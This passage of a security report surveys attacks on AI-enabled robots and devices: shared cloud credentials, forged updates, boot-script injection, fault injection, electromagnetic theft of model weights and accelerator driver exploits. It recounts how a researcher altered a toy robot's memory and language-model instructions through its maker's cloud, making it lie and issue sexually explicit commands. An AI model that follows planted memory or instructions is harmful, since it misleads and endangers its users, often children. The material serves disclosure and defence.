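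Safety engineers normally want an emergency stop to be as easy as possible to trigger. A stranger who halts a robot dog may do no harm, though a robot that anyone can halt is unreliable for patrols. CVE-2026-12991 is worse because the operator may be unable to send the stop command at all. A robot that can hurt people therefore needs a way to stop that doesn't depend on the network, such as a physical button or a rule that it halts safely when it loses contact with its operator.

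### The maker's cloud

A cloud service has to authenticate and authorize each request. Authentication establishes who or what sent the request. Authorization determines whether that person or device may take the requested action on that particular machine. A hotel has authentication without authorization if it gives every guest a personal key card but programs all the cards to open every room.

Each Shark robot vacuum used a certificate, a kind of digital identity card, to connect to the part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) that relays messages between the vacuums and their owners' apps. A researcher known as tokay0 took a vacuum apart and extracted its certificate. According to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), the certificate allowed its holder to send and receive messages for any Shark device in the same AWS region, a geographical group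 of Amazon data centres. A penetration tester quoted in Rogerson's *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (2026) calls this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

tokay0 used this certificate to control a second vacuum. On models with the right hardware, an attacker could watch through the camera and copy the map of the home. The vacuum also stored its Wi-Fi password unencrypted, so a flaw in the cloud could give an attacker what they needed for a later attack on the local network.

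During 24 hours in one region, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers, and about 674,000 of those devices sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature. The smaller figure is a rough measure of how many vacuums one certificate might have controlled. The only vacuum known to have been hijacked is tokay0's own second one.

The researcher reported the flaw in March 2026 (James, 2026, *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*). It was still open when the press wrote about it on 17 July. SharkNinja closed it three days later by narrowing permissions on the server, so owners had nothing to install. The company then told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the matter (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026). A mistake in changing permissions for a large fleet can disconnect legitimate devices. That risk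 may explain some of the delay, but probably not all of the more than four months.

In October 2026 a similar case became public at Energize Lab, which makes a talking toy robot called Eiliko. The researcher was Sammy Azdoufal, who had also found the flaw in DJI's servers. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), summarizing an investigation by The Verge, reports that he could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children. To test the claim, a reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

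Azdoufal also changed the behaviour of the reporter's Eiliko by altering its memory and the way its language model responded. The toy then used a false name for the reporter, spoke of a car crash that had supposedly killed both parents, and argued that the Earth is flat. Some safeguards still worked. For instance, the toy advised against getting into a stranger's car. But in a later test, it issued sexually explicit commands.

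This required no root access and no new firmware. The toy's language model probably runs on a server, in which case Eiliko isn't strictly an AI device. But the attack would work just as well on a robot that runs its own model and fetches its memory or instructions from the cloud. The service should let only the owner's account read or change that memory or those instructions. Azdoufal demonstrated the manipulation on one toy. He said an attacker could do the same to all 68,000 at once, which is plausible given how much data he could reach, but he didn't try it.

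### How far one stolen credential reaches

The cases so far differ more in the number of victims one success could produce than in the skill they required. A useful measure is reach, the number of devices an attacker can control with one stolen credential, such as a password, key, certificate or token.

Suppose a maker has sold *N* robots, and an attacker buys *k* of them and tries to extract the credential from each, succeeding with probability *q* each time. If all robots share one credential, a single success is enough, and the expected number of robots under the attacker's control is

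*N* × [1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*].

If each robot has its own credential, and this credential works only for that robot, the expected number is just *k* × *q*.

If an attacker buys three of 10,000 robots and has a 50% chance of success with each, a shared credential gives them 8,750 robots on average. With separate credentials, the average is 1.5, all among the three the attacker bought. At $20,000 per robot, about the price of a G1, the attack costs roughly $7 per hijacked robot with a shared credential and $40,000 with separate ones, twice the price of buying a robot.

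Hiding a shared credential better gives limited protection, because an attacker can buy more robots and keep trying. If the maker reduces the chance of extraction from 50% to 10% per robot, an attacker who buys three robots takes over 2,710 on average, but buying twenty brings the average back up to about 8,800. Shared credentials are also hard to replace, because cancelling a key that the whole fleet uses locks out every customer who hasn't updated. If each robot has its own certificate, the maker can cancel a stolen robot's certificate without affecting the others.

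| Case | Credential | Devices within its reach | What the researcher tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | Keys built into every robot | All affected Unitree robots, but only from Bluetooth range | A demonstration that restarts a robot |
| UniBLEed, before the cloud fix | Any free Unitree account | Any vulnerable G1 EDU, but only from Bluetooth range | Two robots in one room |
| DJI vacuums | One owner's token | Nearly 7,000 in 24 countries | Access through DJI's servers |
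| Shark vacuums | One vacuum's certificate | Possibly about 674,000 in one region | One other vacuum |

Giving each device its own credentials limits an attacker to one device only if the server also enforces that limit. In the Shark case, tokay0 took the certificate from a single vacuum, but the server let it act for the whole region, so it limited access no more than a shared key would have. Similarly, a G1 EDU's individual key gave little protection while Unitree's cloud would decrypt it for anyone.

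Some makers give each device its own key. Sabouri contrasts Boston Dynamics' Spot, which does this, with Unitree's history of credentials that work across a fleet. However, that comparison is based on public documents, and the Shark case shows that separate keys alone don't prevent takeovers.

Mayoral-Vilches reports that the G1 robot's credentials for Unitree's cloud were the same on all devices, and that the robot stored a private key where any program could read it. An AI agent that he ran on the robot found the credentials and prepared to log in. The researchers stopped there for ethical reasons, so it is unclear whether the server would have limited the connection to that one robot.

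### Forged updates

An over-the-air update can replace the software that performs all the other checks, so a device should install one only after confirming that it comes from the maker. The maker normally proves this by signing the update with a secret private key, and the device checks the digital signature with a public key. The public key can verify signatures but not create them, so an attacker who takes the device apart and reads the key still cannot forge an update.

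Encrypting an update is not a substitute for signing it. Encryption hides the update's contents, but if the same key both encrypts and decrypts, anyone who finds that key in the device can make an update that looks genuine. Unitree's updates had a weakness of this sort. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), attackers could get the key material protecting the updates and alter an update that the robot would then trust. The flaw appeared to affect all the products Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026.

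The attacker still has to deliver the forged update, and according to the same entry, there was no publicly documented way to do this without the owner's knowledge. The flaw is therefore most dangerous when combined with another. Someone who broke into the update server could send altered firmware to the whole fleet, and it would pass the robots' checks. Secure boot, if it worked, might still detect the alteration the next time a robot started.

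Even a signed update can be dangerous if it is old. To study the Go2, Laflamme and Ruikai loaded version 1.1.7 of its firmware onto their own robot because UniPwn still worked on that version. An attacker may want to do the same to someone else's robot. A device can prevent this by recording the newest version it has run and refusing anything older.

### The maker's own access

A cloud-connected robot gives its maker some control even when everything works as intended. The owner has to trust the company not to misuse that control, which its employees, a government that can compel it or anyone who steals its keys could also use. Testers often leave this risk out because the maker is paying for the test, but the Unitree Go1, a robot dog from 2021, is a good reason to include it.

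The Go1 contained an undocumented remote access service, CloudSail, that started when the robot was turned on. Once the robot was online, the service built a tunnel through the owner's router. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from the group Austin Hackers Anonymous, explains that anyone with the right management key could take complete control of the robot and use it to enter the owner's network. The owner had never agreed to the tunnel and had no setting to turn it off. According to a SecurityWeek report that CISO2CISO republished, data from the tunnel service listed 1,919 devices, which is roughly how many a single key could reach.

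Makris and Finisterre, who found the tunnel, tested it on each other's robots. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) adds that anyone who came across a public web interface could, without logging in, see where the robots were and watch live video from those online. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been exposed at some point. The researchers first told Unitree of their suspicions in December 2023. They published on 21 March 2025, and Unitree cancelled the key two days later. AHA! still advises owners to disable the service, because Unitree could issue another key.

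AHA! tentatively gave the flaw a severity score of 6.1, which is only medium, partly because the attacker needs a privileged key. That is reasonable for an outside attacker, but such scores miss the risk from the maker, who already had the key.

Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the key, that it had shut the service down and that its newer robots were unaffected. In a statement published by TechBullion, the company said that the tunnel was meant only to demonstrate remote control to customers, and that the Go1 was offline by default. This may well be true. Makris told Axios that he couldn't tell whether the tunnel was a deliberate backdoor or sloppy programming, but a hidden tunnel into the building creates much the same problem for the owner either way.

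The evidence about the newer G1 is weaker than its reputation suggests. Mayoral-Vilches found that the robot connected to two outside servers within five seconds of starting and sent a report every 300 seconds. He intercepted the messages just before encryption and found that they contained the battery's charge and temperature, the robot's orientation, its joint positions and temperatures, a list of running services, and its processor and memory load. He found no notice to the user and no way to opt out.

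He also states in his abstract that the G1 sends audio and visual data, but the messages he describes contain neither. In the companion paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concede that their inspection was too limited to confirm the claim. They observed the robot's microphones and camera feeding its internal channels, and they found software that could stream video to a cloud service. This shows that the robot could send such data, but not that it did.

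The amount of traffic is also evidence against video on these connections. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server, an average of about 2,500 bits per second, which is far too little for video. The study also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second, but that would have come to about 77 million bytes in ten minutes, roughly 400 times what the robot sent, so perhaps the figure describes short bursts. The five-minute reports, at about 4,500 bytes each, account for only a small part of the total, so the robot was evidently sending something else as well, though not continuous video. Other connections, such as the one for the chat feature, could have carried more.

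Unitree replied that its robots work offline by default and connect only after the customer sets up and authorizes the connection, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). The company said the robots may then send "basic product information", such as the serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country, but the study located the servers in China. Much of what the captured messages contain fits Unitree's description, but they also include the position of every joint every few minutes, which most customers would not expect "basic product information" to cover.

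More worryingly, traffic flows in both directions. One of the two permanent connections handles updates and receives commands, so whoever controls the server may be able to change what the robot does. Mayoral-Vilches recommends putting the robot on a separate network and blocking its connections to these servers, or keeping it off all networks in very sensitive places. Those measures would probably work, but they disable some of the robot's functions, and the owner of an isolated robot needs another way to install security fixes.

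## What can an attacker do with the device in hand?

Someone with physical access to a robot can still attack it when its network connections are blocked. A competitor can buy one, a thief can steal one, and armies recover each other's drones. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence found an NVIDIA Jetson Orin module inside one of Russia's newest air-launched cruise missiles, as Leong reports in *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* (2026).

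The simplest physical attack is to take out the storage and copy it. If it is unencrypted, the attacker gets the firmware, the model and any keys kept there. If it is encrypted, the attacker needs the disk key, which the device has to obtain every time it starts, usually with nobody there to type a password. On NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which many robots and drones use, this step turned out to have a serious flaw.

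### A signed script and an unsigned file

Jetson Linux, the operating system for these boards, can encrypt the main part of a device's drive the first time it starts. A small program in the trusted execution environment supplies the passphrase, which even the person installing the software never learns. Each time the device starts after that, a script requests the passphrase, unlocks the drive, and then blocks access to the program so that software running later can't request the passphrase too.

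The script reads some details, such as a name for the encrypted part of the drive, from a settings file. Secure boot covers the script but not this file. In May 2026 the security company ONEKEY found that the script inserted the name into a command and ran it without checking that the setting contained only a name.

Kaiser's *Security Advisory*, published on 3 September 2026, explains how someone holding the board could exploit this. The attacker puts an altered settings file on an unencrypted part of the drive and uses the start-up menu to make the script read it. The script then runs the attacker's text with root access. Because the script has not yet closed access to the passphrase program, the attacker can also obtain the disk key. ONEKEY confirmed that the attack works on a device whose drive is already encrypted.

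Secure boot made no difference, because the flawed script was NVIDIA's own. The trusted execution environment also worked as designed, releasing the passphrase at the intended stage of start-up. Kaiser considers the design of the disk encryption sound. The mistake was a command injection, as in UniPwn, in one fairly simple script.

NVIDIA had already published two flaws in the same start-up software on 31 March 2026. The first, CVE-2026-24154, let an attacker with physical access inject incorrect arguments into the start-up process, according to NIST. The second, CVE-2026-24153, left the passphrase program available when the software should have disabled it. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24153* (2026), an entry from Croatia's computer emergency team, gives this second flaw a score of only 5.2. Kaiser says the two flaws inspired ONEKEY's attack, which he calls a bypass of CVE-2026-24153.

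NIST lists 35.6.4 and 36.5 as the first versions in their branches without CVE-2026-24154, but ONEKEY lists both as vulnerable to the new attack. An owner who had installed the spring update promptly was therefore still exposed.

ONEKEY reported the new flaw on 20 May, and NVIDIA had reproduced it by 17 June. In August NVIDIA said a fix was ready but its partners needed time to install it. ONEKEY extended its usual 90-day deadline by two weeks and then published. By then NVIDIA had released fixed versions (39.2.1, 36.5.2 and 35.6.5) for every major branch except 38, which serves the Jetson T5000 and T4000 modules. The fix removes every place where the script ran assembled text as a command, and it checks the format of each setting. This is more thorough than blocking one dangerous input, which could leave similar flaws elsewhere in the script.

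Owners who can't update can put a password on the start-up menu and set its waiting time to zero. Against a skilled attacker, Kaiser also recommends that the maker burn its own key into the chip's fuses. The board encrypts the relevant menu settings with a key derived from the fuse key, so an attacker could replace those settings on any board that still has the default fuse key. The maker has to do this in the factory, and a buyer can't easily tell whether it did.

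On 24 November of the same year, NVIDIA disclosed ten more flaws in its Jetson and IGX products, one of them critical, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026). Each time NVIDIA releases a new version, a robot maker has to test it with its own software and deliver it to robots that may be offline.

### Flaws that no update can fix

At least a script can be replaced. A mistake in the BootROM lasts as long as the chip.

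At the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, the security researcher Amber Katze showed such a mistake in the Tegra X2, an older NVIDIA chip. She wanted to get Magic Leap's first mixed-reality headset working again after the company made it nearly useless in 2024 by shutting down a server it depended on.

According to Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026), Katze first found two flaws in the headset's bootloader, which NVIDIA publishes as open source, and used them to run unsigned code. She then disturbed the chip as it started up and copied its BootROM. In that copy, she found a serious flaw in the recovery mode, which technicians normally use to reload a device's software over USB.

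According to Katze, an attacker could use the flaw to bypass secure boot on any X2 device whose USB connection they can reach, including Tesla's Autopilot computer. This is plausible because all the chips contain essentially the same code, but some products may make the connection hard to reach. NVIDIA introduced the X2 in 2016 and no longer makes it. Red Hot Cyber reports that later versions fix the most critical flaws. But owners of existing X2 devices can only block access to the USB connection or replace the hardware.

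### Causing a mistake on purpose

Katze copied the BootROM using fault injection. If a processor's supply voltage drops for a fraction of a second, it may skip an instruction or store a wrong value. Most such errors crash the device. But if the processor skips the instruction that stops the start-up after a failed signature check, the device continues as if the check had succeeded.

Researchers had already done this to the X2 in 2021. The chip contained a hidden loader for factory tests, which would run any code it received without checking a signature. NVIDIA disabled the loader in chips for sale by setting fuses, which the BootROM read at every start. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) reports that a brief voltage drop at the right moment made the chip take the wrong branch and open the loader. The researchers could then run their own code with the highest privileges, copy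 the BootROM and extract keys for decrypting later boot stages.

They used cheap, readily available equipment. The first success took about eight hours of automatic searching. Once they knew when to disturb the chip, most attempts to open the loader took less than two seconds. An attacker could therefore hide a small circuit inside a device and repeat the attack every time it starts, without the owner noticing a delay. Hackers have sold implants of this kind for the Nintendo Switch, which uses the X2's predecessor.

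The result is now mainly of historical interest for new products. NVIDIA confirmed it and told the researchers that all its newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures. The study does not show that an Orin board has the same weakness, but NVIDIA's assurance is not test evidence that the board is free of it.

An invented example shows why a low success rate gives little protection. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001 and takes two seconds, including the restart. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

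1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The chance of at least one success reaches one half at *n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.999, or about 693 attempts, so half of all attackers would succeed within about 23 minutes. About 99% would succeed within 4,600 attempts, which take a little over two and a half hours.

A designer can change any of the three quantities in this calculation:

- Making each attempt less likely to succeed helps a great deal. At one in a million, half of attackers would need more than 16 days. Checking a critical condition twice is one way to do this, because the attacker then has to disturb both checks.
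- Making each attempt slower helps less. A forced wait of one minute after every failure raises the 23 minutes to about 12 hours.
- Limiting the number of attempts works well for a single device. If it locks permanently after 100 failures, the attacker has a 9.5% chance. With ten devices, though, the chance of breaking at least one is 63%.

An attacker can also misuse a permanent lock. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who deliberately triggers a device's tamper alarm may be able to shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment.

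The example assumes that the attacker already knows how and when to disturb the chip. In the 2021 study, learning this took eight hours and using it took seconds. A useful test report gives both times, so that the maker knows how long it takes to break the first device and each one after it.

Makers can also cover the sensitive parts of a circuit board with hard resin or metal, but an attacker who needs to succeed only once could move the chip to their own board. Newer chips may contain sensors that detect voltage changes. The RP2350, a small Raspberry Pi controller rather than an AI chip, has these sensors. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes how the company's researchers broke the chip's protections with a laser instead of voltage changes. They regained debugging access that should have been permanently disabled and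 recovered a secret from it. The attack required destructive preparation and about $250,000 of laboratory equipment, which is more than most thieves could afford.

### Listening to the chip

An attacker may also learn a model's weights without reading any file, by measuring the electromagnetic emissions of the chip that runs it.

A neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running total:

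*s*(new) = *s*(old) + *w* × *x*.

If the attacker knows the old total and the input *x*, only the weight *w* is secret. Storing the new total flips some bits in the chip's memory, and the emissions depend slightly on how many flip. Suppose the total is 8 (1000 in binary) and the input is 2. A weight of 1 would change the total to 10 (1010) and flip one bit, while a weight of 3 would change it to 14 (1110) and flip two.

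One recording is much too noisy to show this difference, so the attacker records the chip processing many different inputs and predicts, for every possible weight, how many bits would flip each time. The weight whose predictions best match the recordings is probably the right one. The attacker then knows the new total and can go on to the next weight.

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues did this in *BarraCUDA* (2023) on two Jetson boards, the Nano and the newer Orin Nano. They removed the heatsinks, cooled the chips with a fan and held a probe next to small components near the chip. In *Kraken* (March 2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues improved the method and attacked Tensor Cores, the parts of NVIDIA's chips that specialize in neural network arithmetic.

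Graphics chips run calculations in groups of 32. The earlier attack predicted the emissions of one calculation and treated the other 31 as noise. The new attack adds up the predicted emissions of all the calculations in the group that use the same weight. It can also combine several moments from one recording, because the network uses each weight many times. In one favourable case, about 10,000 recordings were enough to identify a weight.

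| | *BarraCUDA*, Jetson boards | *Kraken*, Jetson Orin Nano | *Kraken*, RTX 4090 desktop card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Probe beside the chip | Probe just above the chip | 100 cm, through glass |
| Recordings (traces) | Up to 20 million | About 100,000 to 300,000 on average | 2 million |
| What the attacker needs | The model's architecture and an identical board to practise on | The same, and control of the inputs | Seven neighbouring weights |
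| What the researchers recovered | Weights from the first two layers of an image model | All 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network | One weight exactly; short lists for two others |

The most striking result, at 100 cm, is also the least useful to an attacker. It involved a powerful desktop card, not a robot's computer. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before the target, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. In tests on three parts of a language model, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. The Kraken paper says that exploiting the leak at this distance isn't yet practical and that metal shielding would stop it. Shielding helps much less when the attacker can open the case.

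Neither study recovered a complete model. On the Jetson Nano, collecting the recordings took ten days, and recovering each weight then took six minutes of computing. At that rate, one computer would need 57 years to recover a model with five million weights. The work is easy to divide, so a thousand computers could in principle do it in three weeks, but the attacker would also need good recordings for every layer.

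A common way to adapt a public model is to train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged. If a company has done this, a thief who can download the original may need to steal only the added weights, as *Kraken* points out. But neither team has demonstrated this on a robot's model.

NVIDIA acknowledged the *BarraCUDA* findings and advised users to prevent physical access. That advice is sensible for a machine in a locked factory but doesn't help much if the machine is on a pavement. Most attackers who want a model would look for an easier route first. Someone who obtained the disk key through a flaw like ONEKEY's could copy the complete model file from the drive without a probe or statistical analysis. A maker should therefore fix its start-up scripts before addressing emissions.

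### The price of hiding the weights

The best-studied defence against such measurements is masking, which splits each secret value into random parts. To hide a single bit, for example, the chip picks a random bit and stores it with a second bit that records whether the secret matches the random one. Each stored bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so measuring only one of them reveals nothing about the secret. The chip has to calculate with the parts without combining them along the way.

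Masking increases the chip area or time that every operation needs. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey and colleagues, 2021) reports an "area-delay" product 4.7 to 5.4 times that of an unprotected design. This is chip area multiplied by time, so a design that is twice as large and takes two and a half times as long would have a product five times as large. An earlier fully masked design, *BoMaNet* (2020), took up 5.9 times the area of an unprotected one, even though it ran an especially simple kind of network with single-bit weights.

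A fivefold overhead would be hard to accept in a battery-powered robot that has to recognize a pedestrian in time. A robot maker also can't add these circuits to a chip it buys from NVIDIA.

Dubey and colleagues' masked design withstood millions of recordings, but only in a first-order test, which analyzes each moment separately. An attacker who combines measurements from the moments when the chip handles the different parts may still recover the secret. Oesch and colleagues add that masking must cover everything done with the weights, including moving them to and from memory.

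Shuffling, which randomizes the order of the calculations, adds less overhead, but other researchers have recovered the order from the chip's emissions. Another proposal is to rewrite the weights at every start without changing what the model does. In many networks, for example, the device can double all the weights leading into a neuron and halve those leading out, and the output stays the same. This makes measurements from different starts harder to combine. Oesch and colleagues consider this weaker than masking, because it doesn't hide whether a weight is positive or negative, or which neurons are active. An attacker can also still take many measurements between two starts, and rounding errors may slightly change the model's output. Nobody knows yet whether rewriting the weights would make theft much harder than shuffling does.

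### Limits of trusted execution environments

Keeping the whole model inside the trusted execution environment protects it from malware in the main operating system, but doesn't shield the chip from a probe or a voltage drop. Plundervolt, an attack from 2020, broke Intel's version, SGX, by using software to misuse the processor's power controls, much as CLKSCREW had done to Arm's. Both are old attacks on particular chips, but they show that a claim about a trusted execution environment needs to come with a list of the physical attacks the maker tested.

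Designers who can fit only some of a model's layers inside a trusted execution environment also have to decide which ones. Research on the TEESlice system showed that the natural choice of whichever layers fit or run fastest there is flawed when the model is adapted from a public one, because an attacker can use the public original to work out much of what the designers meant to hide. TEESlice therefore separates the public and private parts before training and protects the private ones.

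Another design, Slalom, runs the heavy arithmetic on an ordinary accelerator outside the protected environment, and the protected code checks the results. This detects tampering, but the accelerator still handles the weights in readable form. Oesch and colleagues therefore treat checking a calculation and keeping the model secret as separate problems.

They think the environment is most useful for controlling which devices get the model. Through a procedure called remote attestation, a device has to prove to a server that it is running approved software before it receives the model or the decryption key. This would keep a modified robot from getting a new model. It would not have stopped ONEKEY's attack if the proof covered only the signed programs, since those were all genuine.

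### Does one captured device endanger the others?

Oesch and colleagues argue that the main danger of physical attacks is that what an attacker learns from one captured device may work against all the others. Repeating a physical attack on every robot looks slow and expensive, but the attacker would not need to touch the other robots. The knowledge could carry over in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

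Shared keys are the clearest case, as in UniPwn, where all of a maker's robots contained the same ones. Weaker forms of sharing can arise by accident. NIST's *CVE-2026-24148* describes an insecure default in NVIDIA's Jetson software that could expose encrypted data. According to ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, the flaw could affect all systems that have the same machine ID. Each device should have a different ID, but they may share one if, for instance, a maker prepares one drive and copies it to every robot. Unique keys largely solve the problem, as long as the server limits each key to its own device.

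Unique keys do not stop an attacker from studying the firmware. Katze, for example, took the code from one X2 and found a flaw that probably exists in all of them, although exploiting it still requires a USB cable. If an attacker studying a captured robot's firmware finds a flaw in its Bluetooth or cloud connection, they can exploit it from a distance, as the researchers who took apart robot vacuums did. The manufacturer can fix a flaw by updating the fleet only if the flaw isn't in the silicon.

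The third route, developing adversarial inputs on a stolen model, is specific to AI. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this route for models in phone apps. In a preliminary experiment, several existing defences gave some protection when the attacker had no inside knowledge of the target. When the attacker had an identical copy, all of them failed except retraining the model with different settings, which is expensive.

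Zhang and colleagues propose a way to give every user a different model using fewer resources. Their system, VeilNN, inserts extra neurons whose effects cancel out, changes the weights slightly, and splits, adds and merges layers. This reduced the success of attacks carried over from one copy to another by 49% on average and 81% in the best case. However, an attacker who can try several inputs may need only one that works.

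The mathematical argument for VeilNN is weaker than its test results. Zhang and colleagues give an upper limit for the attack's success that is proportional to cos θ, where θ is the angle between the directions in which the two models are easiest to fool. Their formula assumes that VeilNN changes certain numbers describing each model by only a small fraction. Even if that fraction is 10%, cos θ, which is 1 for identical models, can't fall below about 0.98, so the limit drops by at most about 2%. Most of the measured benefit must therefore come from something the formula leaves out, perhaps the changes to the layers.

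It is also unclear how well the method works against an attacker who has several devices. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reconstruct the original model by statistically comparing many copies, and they rearrange the layers partly to prevent this. Oesch and colleagues note that adversarial inputs often work across independently trained models, so devices with different weights may still share weaknesses.

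The tests used models, not captured robots. A robot's camera sees a sign at changing distances and angles, and its controller may ignore a brief mistake, so an attack that fools the model may not change what the robot does. To find out whether giving devices different models protects a fleet, Oesch and colleagues propose extracting models from one or more devices, using them to build attacks, and measuring how often the attacks succeed on devices the attacker hasn't seen.

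Varying the model from robot to robot would have drawbacks even if it worked. The maker would have to show that thousands of variants are safe instead of one, and do so again at every update. An attacker could still use a shared key or firmware flaw to break into a robot running any variant. When a maker discovers that someone has captured a robot, it can cancel that robot's keys and stop its updates, but it can't get the stolen weights back.

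## Can an attacker go through the AI chip, or change the model it runs?

Unlike copying a robot's model, other attacks on the model or the accelerator that runs it change how the robot works. The software that operates an accelerator runs with high privileges, so a mistake in it can give an ordinary app root access. The model is data, and an attacker who alters it can change what the robot does while the firmware stays genuine. Spies and police have broken into phones through accelerator software, but the evidence for altered models comes almost entirely from laboratories.

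### From file to accelerator

A model passes through several parts of a device before it recognizes anything, and each has its own weakness.

1. **Storage** holds the weights, usually beside smaller files that list the labels ("person", "door") and describe how to prepare an image. If the maker hasn't signed these files, anyone who can write to the storage can replace them.
2. **The loader** reads the files and builds the network in memory. A careless loader may run code hidden in a file.
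3. **The driver** gives the accelerator access to that memory. It belongs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in it can lead to root access.
4. **Memory** holds the weights for as long as the device uses the model, perhaps for days. Another program may be able to alter them there after every check has passed.
5. **The accelerator** does the arithmetic and returns the result. The driver can go wrong again here if it accepts the reply unchecked.

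### Drivers that ordinary apps can reach

Every app on a phone runs in a sandbox that keeps it from reaching other apps' data. But an accelerator reads and writes memory directly, so the kernel has to control which parts of memory the accelerator can use for each app. An app that uses the accelerator to blur the background of a video call therefore sends requests to some of the most privileged code on the phone, and blocking those requests would disable the feature.

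The best-documented attack of this kind used CVE-2024-43047, a flaw in Qualcomm's driver for its digital signal processor. This part of the chip processes sound and images efficiently, and on many phones also runs neural networks. According to Amnesty International's *Serbia*, the Serbian authorities used a tool from the phone forensics company Cellebrite to exploit the flaw and gain privileged access to an environmental activist's phone. The flaw affected millions of Android devices until Qualcomm released a fix in October 2024.

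A driver counts how many tasks are using each region of memory and releases the region when the count reaches zero. Jenkins (2024), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, explains that Qualcomm's driver could lower the count for the wrong region. When the signal processor finished a task, the driver searched for the region that the task had used, but sometimes found an overlapping one. It could then release memory that another task still needed. If an attacker fills the released memory with their own data, the kernel may treat this data as its own records. Programmers call this mistake a use-after-free, and it often gives the attacker full control of the device.

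Conghui Wang of Amnesty found a more direct way to reach the same flaw. An attacker could load their own unsigned program onto the signal processor and have it return a false reply, making the driver release memory that was still in use. The fix, quoted in Security Affairs' *Qualcomm fixed a zero-day exploited limited, targeted attacks*, makes the driver release a memory region only when it finds a matching reference. A driver has to check data from the accelerator as carefully as data from the app.

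Google had only six crash logs, not the attackers' program. Jenkins and his colleague Jann Horn searched the driver for flaws that might explain the crashes and found six in less than three months. CVE-2024-43047 fitted the logs best. Jenkins concedes that this isn't proof, but he is confident that real attackers were exploiting the driver. At least one of the six flaws is impractical to exploit because it takes at least 14 hours to trigger. The slow repairs are more worrying, since Qualcomm missed the industry's usual 90-day deadline for two of the flaws, and one was still unfixed after 145 days.

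Restricting which apps can open a driver does not always keep other apps from reaching it. Apps could not open Qualcomm's driver directly, but on at least some phones they could get limited access through a system service.

Attackers have also exploited the driver for Samsung's neural processing unit, a dedicated neural chip. Jin, of Android Security Research, describes an attack program from early 2021 that used the flaw CVE-2022-22265. Its developers had modified a public demonstration of an earlier flaw, which suggests that they found the new one by looking for similar mistakes. Unprivileged users could open the driver until the middle of that year. A researcher reported the flaw to Samsung in September 2021. According to MITRE's *CVE-2022-22265* (2022), the US government added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 18 September 2023, about two and a half years after the attack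 program's date. A tester who checks only for flaws in that catalogue will miss some that attackers are already using.

Samsung's driver had more mistakes of this kind. STAR Labs' *(CVE-2025-23095) Samsung Exynos NPU Driver Double Free Leading to Privilege Escalation* describes how an error during set-up on the Galaxy S24+ could make the driver release the same memory twice, which an ordinary app could use to gain root access. STAR Labs reported the flaw on 8 December 2024, and Samsung patched it 178 days later. STAR Labs also found two missing length checks in the driver, and all three flaws have a CVSS score of 7.8. The write-up describes no real attacks that used the double release. Since an ordinary app could reach the driver on this phone, the restriction from 2021 either didn't apply to it or could be bypassed.

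More recent attacks went through graphics chips, which many devices also use for neural networks. These attacks can start from a web page, because browsers pass drawing instructions from websites to the graphics chip's software. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch existed. It describes five ways out of a browser's sandbox, three of which used graphics software for Qualcomm's Adreno chips, Arm's Mali chips and Apple devices.

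The Adreno flaw, CVE-2025-27038, was in a library that runs outside the kernel, so it gave attackers control of only the browser's graphics process. They combined it with a flaw in the browser and another in the kernel driver. For the Mali flaw, Google changed the browser's graphics layer to reject the dangerous sequence of instructions before it reaches the library. This kind of fix is useful when a chip maker's patch would take months.

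Spies were still using the Adreno flaw in 2026. Sekoia's *Poisoned Source*, published in November, describes a large campaign by APT29, a group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, against visitors to hijacked and fake websites. Sharma (2026) reports in *Hackers used Chrome and Snapdragon GPU flaws to hack Android phones* that opening such a page in an outdated version of Chrome was enough for a phone to be hacked. The attackers took browser cookies, saved logins and Wi-Fi passwords, and seem to have been targeting diplomats and people connected with the war in Ukraine. Patches for every flaw they used existed before the campaign began, so an up-to-date phone was safe. The stolen Wi-Fi passwords could also help an attacker reach robots and cameras on the victims' networks.

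Another Qualcomm flaw, CVE-2026-21385, affects 234 chipsets, according to CyberScoop. It is in a graphics and display component that adds data to memory without checking whether there is enough room. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google told Qualcomm about the flaw on 18 December 2025, Qualcomm told its customers on 2 February, and Android's March update included the patch. Google saw signs of "limited, targeted exploitation", but Qualcomm wouldn't say how many victims there were.

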